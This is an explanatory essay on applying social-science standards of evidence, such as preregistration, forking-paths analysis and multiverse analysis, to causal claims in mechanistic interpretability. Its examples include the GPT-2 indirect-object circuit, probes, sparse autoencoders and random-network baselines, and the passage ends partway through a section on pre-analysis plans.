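# Social science standards of explanation applied to claims about the internals of AI models

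## Claims about a model's internals and explanations fitted after the fact

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of its results are causal claims, such as that a certain group of components carries out a certain task, or that a certain pattern of internal numbers represents a certain concept. Political scientists and economists have argued over causal claims about wars, elections and economic growth for much longer, and they have developed standards for telling an explanation from a story fitted to the facts afterwards. These standards include writing down a hypothesis before seeing the data, predicting cases that were not used to build the theory, and stating the assumptions behind a causal interpretation. Interpretability researchers have begun to borrow some of them. How well the standards transfer depends on what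 a network is and on the kind of mistake they are meant to catch.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, to produce better outputs, and nobody writes the procedure that results. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it was using Fourier transforms.

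A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, which determines how probable that token is as the next one. The numbers, or lists of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing an input are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position in the text has a running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one word puts a weight on each earlier word (it "attends" to the words with large weights) and copies information from them. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the numbers at a single position.

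Neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent a concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set, without needing a concept chosen in advance. People then inspect the text that activates each feature and label it. Both tools pick up correlations. An accurate probe shows that information can be extracted from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Some early probes did not even show that the information could be extracted. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more from random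 embeddings than from trained representations.

Researchers intervene on a model's components to learn what effects they have. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see how the output changes. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs, which removes what varies across those inputs but keeps what is constant. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on a sentence about Mary and on the same sentence about Anna, paste one head's activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the output shifts towards "Anna". With enough such experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually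 score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

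A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The claim was that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement this procedure.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes, and took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three heads in the late layers sharply cut the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to the correct name. Separately, they simulated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name, and found that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. Four other heads steer the name movers' attention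 away from the repeated name, using input from earlier heads that detect the repetition.

Surprisingly, knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads then did the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers".

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests its finished circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In the faithfulness test, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Completeness requires the circuit C and the whole model M to perform alike after the same set of heads K is removed from both. If F is the average logit difference, then |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for damaging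 sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. Minimality requires every head to be needed, and each did make some difference, though in the weakest cases only 1% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so the faithfulness score by itself gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

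Wang and colleagues measured logit differences, attention weights and copying rates under particular interventions, on sentences from 15 templates. From these they inferred that the heads have the roles their names suggest and together run the three-step procedure. The support for this is uneven. The copying check supports the label "name mover" well, but the researchers omitted further checks on the heads that detect repetition, for lack of time. They also did not explain what the MLPs do, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour. *Position* (2026) criticises them for not stating the assumptions under which their data would single out this circuit.

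Wang and colleagues did draw one prediction from their account. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then mentioning Mary a second time should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. The model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time when an extra sentence mentioned Mary, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. This result is stronger evidence than the 87% figure because such sentences weren't used to build the circuit, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found them without it.

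Later work has qualified most of this. The number of heads depends on the version of the paper, and the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference's website has 28. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the faithfulness test with small changes of method. In one variation, they ablated connections instead of whole heads, which is closer to what the circuit hypothesis describes. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Scores also varied widely between sentences.

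The backup heads have a new interpretation as well. Earlier researchers had deleted the signal from key components outright, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened it by degrees. If a head switches on only after damage, its response should stay flat until the damage reaches some threshold and then rise. Of the ten heads in the circuit that their intervention could reach, seven instead responded in proportion to how much the signal was weakened, and all seven pulled against the signal. On this reading, an apparent backup is a counterweight that was already active, and deleting the signal releases it.

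He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked only for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last word. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence with a different answer, and counted a success when the model switched to that answer. A success rate above 90% takes three heads in GPT-2 small, and two in each of five models that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in their training seed. This does not refute the earlier count of 26 heads, because carrying the answer at the end is a smaller task than working it out from the beginning. But it does show how much "the circuit" for a task depends on the test and on the training run.

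### What post hoc fitting is

Post hoc fitting means choosing or adjusting an explanation after seeing the results it is then used to explain. Such an explanation could not have failed to fit those results. People often compare this to a marksman firing at a barn and then painting the target around the hole.

Timing is only a rough guide to whether this has happened. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, takes a better criterion, use novelty, from the philosopher John Worrall. Evidence can test a hypothesis if nobody used information about that evidence to construct the hypothesis. A ten-year-old result can therefore test a theory whose author didn't know about it. By this criterion, the patching results that picked out the circuit's three heads cannot also confirm that those heads matter, but the copying check can serve as a test because it could have come out the other way.

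The best-known form of the problem is what social psychology calls HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. In an invented example from Rubin, a psychologist predicts that expressing prejudice raises self-esteem but finds that it lowers it. The psychologist then writes a paper predicting the decrease and never mentions the original hypothesis. Kerr's concept is about reporting, so it is narrower than post hoc fitting, which a researcher can do openly. HARKing doesn't require dishonesty, because, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes, hindsight bias and confirmation bias can lead people to do it without realizing.

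Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to fit explanations after the fact. Kerr suspected that it does more harm than good but left the question to further research. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) objects that a theory built after the fact can still be falsifiable, provided that researchers test it against later data. That seems right, so the question becomes whether anyone runs that test.

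Three other things go by similar names or look similar.

Researchers ordinarily find hypotheses by exploring, which is acceptable if they report it as exploration. Someone who notices a pattern in a network's attention heads and publishes it as a conjecture has not claimed that the pattern confirms anything. Even strict advocates of preregistration accept this; *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks only that researchers label exploratory work as exploratory.

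Statistical overfitting happens when a procedure with many adjustable parts fits the chance features of a particular sample. It can spoil a test even of a hypothesis fixed years in advance, but fresh data from the same source will usually expose it. In a study by He and colleagues, there were 855 cases where a search had proposed a set of heads and the claim that one head fewer would be enough was false of every set the search had tried. The search's own estimates, from 256 pairs of prompts, still supported that claim in 151 of those cases (18%), while estimates from 2,000 sampled prompts supported it in about 3%. A wrong explanation fitted after the fact can survive a test on fresh data, because the pattern it describes may be real. A million more sentences from the same 15 templates would not show whether "name mover" is the right description of a head that moves names in those templates.

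A language model's own account of its reasoning is a different matter again. Asked why it answered "Mary", a model will generate a reason, and writers on AI often call such text a post hoc rationalisation. But the text is one more output of the network, and it may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. In post hoc fitting it is the researcher who supplies the story. (The phrase "post-hoc interpretability", which Miller and colleagues use for the whole field, means only that the analysis comes after training.)

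The 2022 paper is not a case of HARKing by these definitions. Wang and colleagues described their search in order, including the surprises, and published the test their circuit failed. It is harder to tell whether they fitted parts of the explanation after the fact, because they named heads after looking at what the heads did, and only some of the names were then checked independently. An unsigned *Case Study* of the circuit adds that its discovery and evaluation relied on the same family of methods, so agreement between the two is weaker support than agreement with an unrelated method would be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues more generally that a sceptical reader cannot tell from a single claim of this sort whether the researcher found a mechanism or "fit a story to noise".

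### Why social scientists met the problem early

Historians and political scientists have blamed the First World War on the alliance system, mobilisation timetables, domestic politics and misjudgement, but nobody can rerun July 1914 without the alliances to see what happens. Comparing many wars is of limited help, because wars are few, differ in dozens of ways at once, and influence later wars. When there are more plausible causes than cases, some combination of causes will fit every case, and it may be decades before there is a new case to test that explanation.

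Psychologists can at least run another experiment, but each one takes time and participants, and journals have favoured supported hypotheses. Rubin cites a comparison of 215 published articles with 127 unpublished dissertations in industrial and organisational psychology, which found a larger share of supported hypotheses in the articles. He also collects six surveys in which between 27% and 58% of researchers admitted to some form of HARKing at least once. The questions differed between surveys, and people tend to under-report what they think looks bad.

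A trained network is much more convenient to study, at least for people who have its parameters. Outsiders don't have the parameters of many commercial models.

- **Observation.** Archives are partial and people misremember. In a network a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, with no laboratory work, an advantage that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, urges the field to exploit. The recordings are numbers, however, and come without any statement of what they mean.
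- **Reruns.** The same parameters and the same input give the same activations, apart from small rounding effects, so an experimenter can repeat a run exactly and change one thing. Training the network again is another matter. It costs far more and yields a different network: across ten training runs of one small language model, all at least 91% accurate on the indirect-object task, He and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads carrying the answer ranged from one head to five.
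- **Intervention.** A political scientist cannot remove a country's courts for an afternoon and then put them back. Anyone with the parameters can delete a component, restore it and delete another, thousands of times over. Saphra and Wiegreffe draw the same contrast with the human brain.

A network is still not transparent. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so even a fully observed model yields only finite samples of interventions, as He and colleagues point out. When explanations are easy to test, it is also easy to try a hundred and keep the one that fits. Many may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several circuits, and several readings of a single circuit, that fit the same very small network.

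## How flexible analysis finds an explanation for anything

Anyone analysing a dataset must decide which cases to leave out, how to code the answers, what to control for and which subgroups to compare. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. The term comes from a 2011 paper by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who argued that analysts who make such choices freely and don't disclose them can present almost anything as statistically significant. By convention, a result is usually called significant if a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

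When there is no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that twenty independent tests all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the twenty tests must then meet a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. The correction only works if the analyst knows how many tests there were.

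That number is hard to determine in a search for a circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them. No search tries all these sets, and many are nearly identical, so they are far from independent tests. Still, with so many possible sets, the existence of one that passes a faithfulness test is weak evidence that it describes how the model works. If only one set in a billion billion passed without describing how the model works, about 30 billion such sets would exist.

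### Forking paths

A researcher who ran only one test can still have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four situations:

- The question allows only one test.
- Several tests are possible, and the researcher settles every detail of one before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs one test but settles its details after seeing the data, and would have run a different test on different data.
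- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, T(y; φ) is a test applied to data y with analytic choices φ. Preregistration fixes φ in advance. On a forking path, the choices depend on the data, so the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). A p-value is the share of hypothetical repeated datasets that would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those other datasets. Researchers often answer such criticism by saying that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken believe them, and regret that words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" suggest a deliberate search.

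They imagine a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths test with questions about either health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. The researcher can also include or exclude independents and divide a seven-point party scale in several places. Each choice is reasonable, but together they let the researcher find support for the hypothesis in very different data.

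The same paper gives a real example, a study of men's upper-body strength and their views on redistributing wealth. The study's main result was that strength went with opposition to redistribution more closely among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this result was not significant on the questionnaire scale from the Danish study, but it became significant once the researchers dropped two items they judged unreliable. Gelman and Loken grant that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions still depended on the data.

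They add that multiple comparisons would do much less harm if effects and samples were large and measurement error small. Research on networks often meets these conditions, which makes chance findings easier to avoid, but different analytic choices can still lead to different explanations.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how much competent analysts' results differ. They gave 73 teams, made up of 161 researchers, the same cross-country survey data and asked each team to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the participants, 83% had taught courses on data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. They were also free of the usual pressure to find something striking. The teams' estimates nevertheless ranged from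 large negative effects of immigration to large positive ones.

Breznau and colleagues had expected to explain the spread because they observed every step of each team's work and measured the analysts' expertise and beliefs. But 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). Most of the spread seems to come from many small decisions that add up, rather than from bias or incompetence, which better incentives or training should reduce. Results also varied in an earlier study, in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

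Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the 73 teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, and immigration might not affect support for all these policies in the same way. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that careful specification matters, but said they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point weakens the study as evidence about immigration, since some of the teams' results may differ because they answer different questions. But someone reading a single team's paper would still see only one estimate and would not know that another team's had the opposite sign.

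### Running every defensible analysis

Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces the single estimate with all the estimates that reasonable choices would produce. The closely related specification-curve analysis of Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson does the same. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* notes that economists had long done something similar, called extreme bounds analysis.

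1. List the decisions that the analysis requires.
2. For each decision, list the options that a competent analyst could defend, with reasons.
3. Combine the options. In the maths-test example, three ways of dividing the party scale, two ways of treating independents and four choices of subgroup give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. Drop any combination that makes no sense.
4. Run all of them.
5. Show all the results. A specification curve sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks, under each one, the choices that produced it.
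6. Test the results as a set, by asking whether a curve like this would be surprising if there were no effect.

The reader can then see whether a conclusion depends on one questionable choice. But the share of specifications that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true, because the analyst chose which specifications to include. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse padded with unjustified alternatives becomes an analytic "black hole". An analyst can just as easily leave out defensible options. When Bertran and colleagues (2026) had AI agents analyse one dataset, the results differed about as much as those of human teams. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the analyses fitted none of the categories prepared for them.

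### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the many small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random parameters, so it had learned nothing about language or films. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for components of these averages that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the 5% significance threshold. A simple probe trained on the same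 activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the scattered correlations but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference.

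*The Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of failure that are often grouped together as fragility. Estimation error includes small samples, variation between random seeds and missing statistical corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, a problem of causal assumptions with its own literature. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as when a probe can read a concept from activations and the researcher reports that the network computes it. The random BERT case combines estimation error with this mismatch. Ordinary statistics can address the estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes much of the mismatch.

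The comparison works like this. The researcher computes a score, such as probe accuracy, on the trained network, then redraws the parameters at random B times and repeats the whole analysis each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons* applies this to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each:

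- **Sentiment.** In a trained BERT, probes on every layer easily beat random guessing. In no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple majority guess.
- **Places.** Here the model was Pythia-160m, and the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random later layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers ended clearly above the random ones.

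The sentiment result shows that probe accuracy on averaged activations is poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, because much of that accuracy doesn't require training BERT. The result doesn't rule out such a representation.

### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders seem less open to this objection, since people can read the texts that activate a feature and see what they have in common. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they ran the trained model on fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a stable representation.

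A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models.

The features did differ between the trained and random networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. In the random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to only one token or a few. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but they object that the average score misses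 this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing for concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The results are slightly weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the rest of the autoencoder could still learn and could make good use of nearly random directions.

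Their test on artificial data is harder to explain away. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The random seed also affects which features are found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

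### A comparison that political scientists cannot make

An interpretability researcher can remove what training put into a network and leave its architecture untouched, often with little effort. To test a claim about courts and economic growth in the same way, a political scientist would need a hundred countries with the same population and the same constitution on paper but no history, and would have to run the whole study on each. The closest they can come is to shuffle the label "independent courts" among real countries. That breaks the link between courts and growth in the data, but every number still comes from a country with a real past.

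There are several ways to do this, and they answer different questions.

| Null comparison | What it leaves in place | What it means if a finding beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw every parameter | The architecture and the input text | Training contributes to it somewhere in the network |
| Keep the trained embeddings and redraw the later layers | What the model learned about single tokens | The later layers add something |
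| Redraw one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That block matters |
| Rotate the activations at random | Everything a linear probe can read | It depends on particular neurons or axes |
| Use a partly trained copy | What the model had learned by then | Later training added something |
| Shuffle the labels | The network and its activations | The probe isn't merely fitting arbitrary labels |
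| Freeze random parts of an autoencoder | The trained network | Learning those parts improves the score |
| Draw random circuits of the same size | The trained network | The search did better than blind choice |

The choice of null can reverse the conclusion. Raw embeddings predict the locations of places far better than guessing does, so a researcher who uses guessing as the baseline will report a map of the world, while one who uses the raw embeddings will report that later layers add a modest improvement. A finding that fails to beat a null can still be true, because a random network does process its input, and an autoencoder may describe that processing correctly. Beating a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* concedes, and two incompatible explanations can both pass it.

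### Fifteen thousand ways to find a circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a preregistered multiverse analysis on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A circuit here is a set of connections between components, and Mahale counts 32,491 connections in the model. The analysis varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every attempt, which left six. Some types of ablation use no replacement inputs, so there were 22 combinations of ablation type and replacement source. The total was 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications.

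Mahale then had a fixed program turn each circuit into a statement such as a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement names the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N specifications give a statement and n_c of them give statement c, then

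F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit, because the threshold rule rejected the others. Their flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but agreeing on a single one would still leave a flip rate of 59.4%.

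These headline figures exaggerate the disagreement about where the behaviour happens. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and about 60% of the surviving specifications were at one of these two sizes. Circuits that differ so much in size are hardly rival accounts of the same thing. Mahale also reports a fairer comparison, which matches circuits of equal size and compares them only by layer. The flip rate is then 27.1%, which is still high for a document meant to tell a regulator how a system works.

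Discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, with flip rates of 27.5% and 42.3% respectively. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits were more consistent, but only because large random circuits touch every component and so always yield the same statement. The searches therefore find something real, but not enough to make different analysts agree. The study covers only one model and one task, so it is unclear whether this holds for others.

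### One mechanism, described too finely?

Two circuits with few connections in common may still be parts of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then sees its beginning again and has to continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common words differed, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the models process rare words separately.

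To check whether the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit did specialised work, Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all conditions shared. Specialised connections should help mainly with the words for which the search had selected them, but the gain on other words was 81–97% as large, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between prompts with rare and common words also worked as well as swapping them between prompts in the same frequency band.

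A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other requiring it to recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and connections specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule. This is a strong control, but a constructed task with two clearly separate routes is easier to diagnose than anything likely to arise in a large model.

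Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the multiverse study. To answer it, Mahale checks whether two circuits get the same examples right, a measure that Makou and colleagues had used. The GPT-2 circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

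The answer is weaker than it sounds. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits that are right 51% of the time barely do the task, so their failure to agree reveals little about the mechanism. Circuits that are nearly always right leave few errors to compare.

Agreement between circuits is also weak evidence for a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues report 78–93% agreement in their four larger models, where circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own band. Two circuits with accuracies in that range and unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92% of examples. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the transfer and swapping experiments.

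Those experiments cover a narrower kind of variation than Mahale's grid, because Makou and colleagues changed the words and mostly kept the method fixed. In Mahale's study, fixing the sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points and fixing the prompt variant lowered it by 0.8, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by 13.8. The two results are compatible because changing the inputs may mostly produce different samples of one mechanism, while changing the metric or the size of the circuit changes what the analyst is asking for. Researchers could test this directly by adding the connections that one metric selects to the core shared by circuits from other metrics, at equal size, and checking whether the added connections help everywhere. Mahale measured agreement between circuits but not transfer.

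## Preregistration in political science and economics

Researchers who preregister a study make a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and pass criteria before they see the relevant data. Medical researchers adopted the practice first. In 2004, twelve medical journals announced that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if it was in a public registry. Political scientists and economists followed about a decade later. They have found preregistration harder than medical researchers have, partly because they often test many hypotheses in one study and have few standard measures.

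### Registry entries, plans and registered reports

Researchers in these fields usually preregister a study with a pre-analysis plan. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers on governance and politics, describes it as a statement of a study's design and analysis. Researchers write the plan before the analysis and generally register it on a third party's website. A full plan names the hypotheses, the direction of each predicted effect, the exact measure of every outcome, the control variables, the subgroups and the statistical model. It also gives rules for handling missing data and outliers and for correcting the results when there are many tests. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, borrow the economist Benjamin Olken's test of clarity, which is that two programmers given the same plan should each be able to prepare the same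 data without asking any questions. A plan to measure "political participation" would fail this test if it gave no further detail.

The American Economic Association's registry requires only minimal information and makes a pre-analysis plan optional, and nobody vets the plans that researchers upload (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*). A trial that economists describe as registered may therefore have no plan, whereas psychologists usually take "preregistered" to mean that one exists.

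For a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the study plan before the authors collect any data. If they approve it, the journal accepts the paper in principle and publishes it whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. In results-blind review, the reviewers judge a manuscript without seeing its results, so they cannot favour striking findings. However, the study may already be finished, and the authors may have tried several analyses before submitting.

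### One experiment, two opposite stories

After Sierra Leone's civil war, a programme called GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio) gave villages grants of $4,667, roughly $100 per household, and tried to make village government more democratic. For example, one of the three people who signed for the village bank account had to be a woman. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) evaluated the programme in 236 villages, which were randomly assigned to take part or not.

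There is no standard measure of how democratic a village is, so the researchers collected data on 334 outcomes. They ran surveys and also had villages make real decisions. For instance, they gave each village a plastic tarpaulin and came back unannounced five months later to see who was using it.

They wrote their plan in stages. In October 2005, before the baseline survey and random assignment, they agreed on a list of hypotheses with the programme's staff. They archived the detailed plan in August 2009, while assistants were still entering the follow-up data and before any analysis, and added a supplement in March 2010 for the outcomes from the surprise visit. The early agreement also had the political purpose of preventing the programme's managers from saying later, if it failed to change one set of outcomes, that they had been aiming at another.

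The plan assigned every outcome to a hypothesis. To test a hypothesis, the researchers coded each of its outcomes so that higher values were better, subtracted the control villages' average, divided by their standard deviation, and averaged the results into one index. They then compared the index between the two groups of villages and corrected for the number of hypotheses.

The programme clearly improved infrastructure and economic welfare. Together with measures of how well the project was carried out, these outcomes rose by 0.30 standard deviations. Across 155 outcomes on institutions and social attitudes, the effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07. Only one of the nine hypotheses in this group, on participation in local government, looked significant by itself (p = 0.045), but its p-value rose to about 0.32 after the correction.

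Casey and colleagues then presented two stories they could have published without the plan. In one, endless meetings tired villagers out, so they managed the tarpaulin badly and lost interest in politics. In the other, villagers learned democratic habits by running their own projects. The table gives four of the six results for the first story and four of the seven for the second.

| Story | Outcome | Control villages | Effect of the programme (percentage points) |
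|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker institutions | Everybody had an equal say over the tarpaulin | 51% | −11 |
| Weaker institutions | The village could show researchers the tarpaulin | 84% | −12 |
| Weaker institutions | Respondent would like to join the village committee | 36% | −4 |
| Weaker institutions | Respondent voted in the 2008 local election | 85% | −4 |
| Stronger institutions | Someone took minutes at the latest meeting | 30% | +14 |
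| Stronger institutions | Respondent belongs to a women's group | 24% | +6 |
| Stronger institutions | Chiefdom officials did not have the most influence over the tarpaulin | 54% | +6 |
| Stronger institutions | Respondent agrees that young people can be good leaders | 76% | +4 |

Every number here is correct, and every difference passes at least the 10% significance threshold when tested alone. But if the programme had no effect on any of the 155 outcomes, about 15 should still pass that threshold by chance, roughly half in each direction, which is enough to write both stories.

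Casey and colleagues departed from their plan while writing the article by adding a twelfth hypothesis, on whether the project had been carried out properly, and sorting the hypotheses into two families. They also regretted not having said in the plan which of several statistical specifications was the main one. They disclosed all this, and the main results were the same under each alternative.

### Registration that informs but does not bind

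Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt (2013), in *Fishing, Commitment, and Communication*, propose that kind of disclosure as a general rule. Under their definition, a researcher fishes if the decision to report an analysis depends on its result. For example, someone fishes if they count a flock of sheep by heads, count it again by legs divided by four, and report whichever number is larger.

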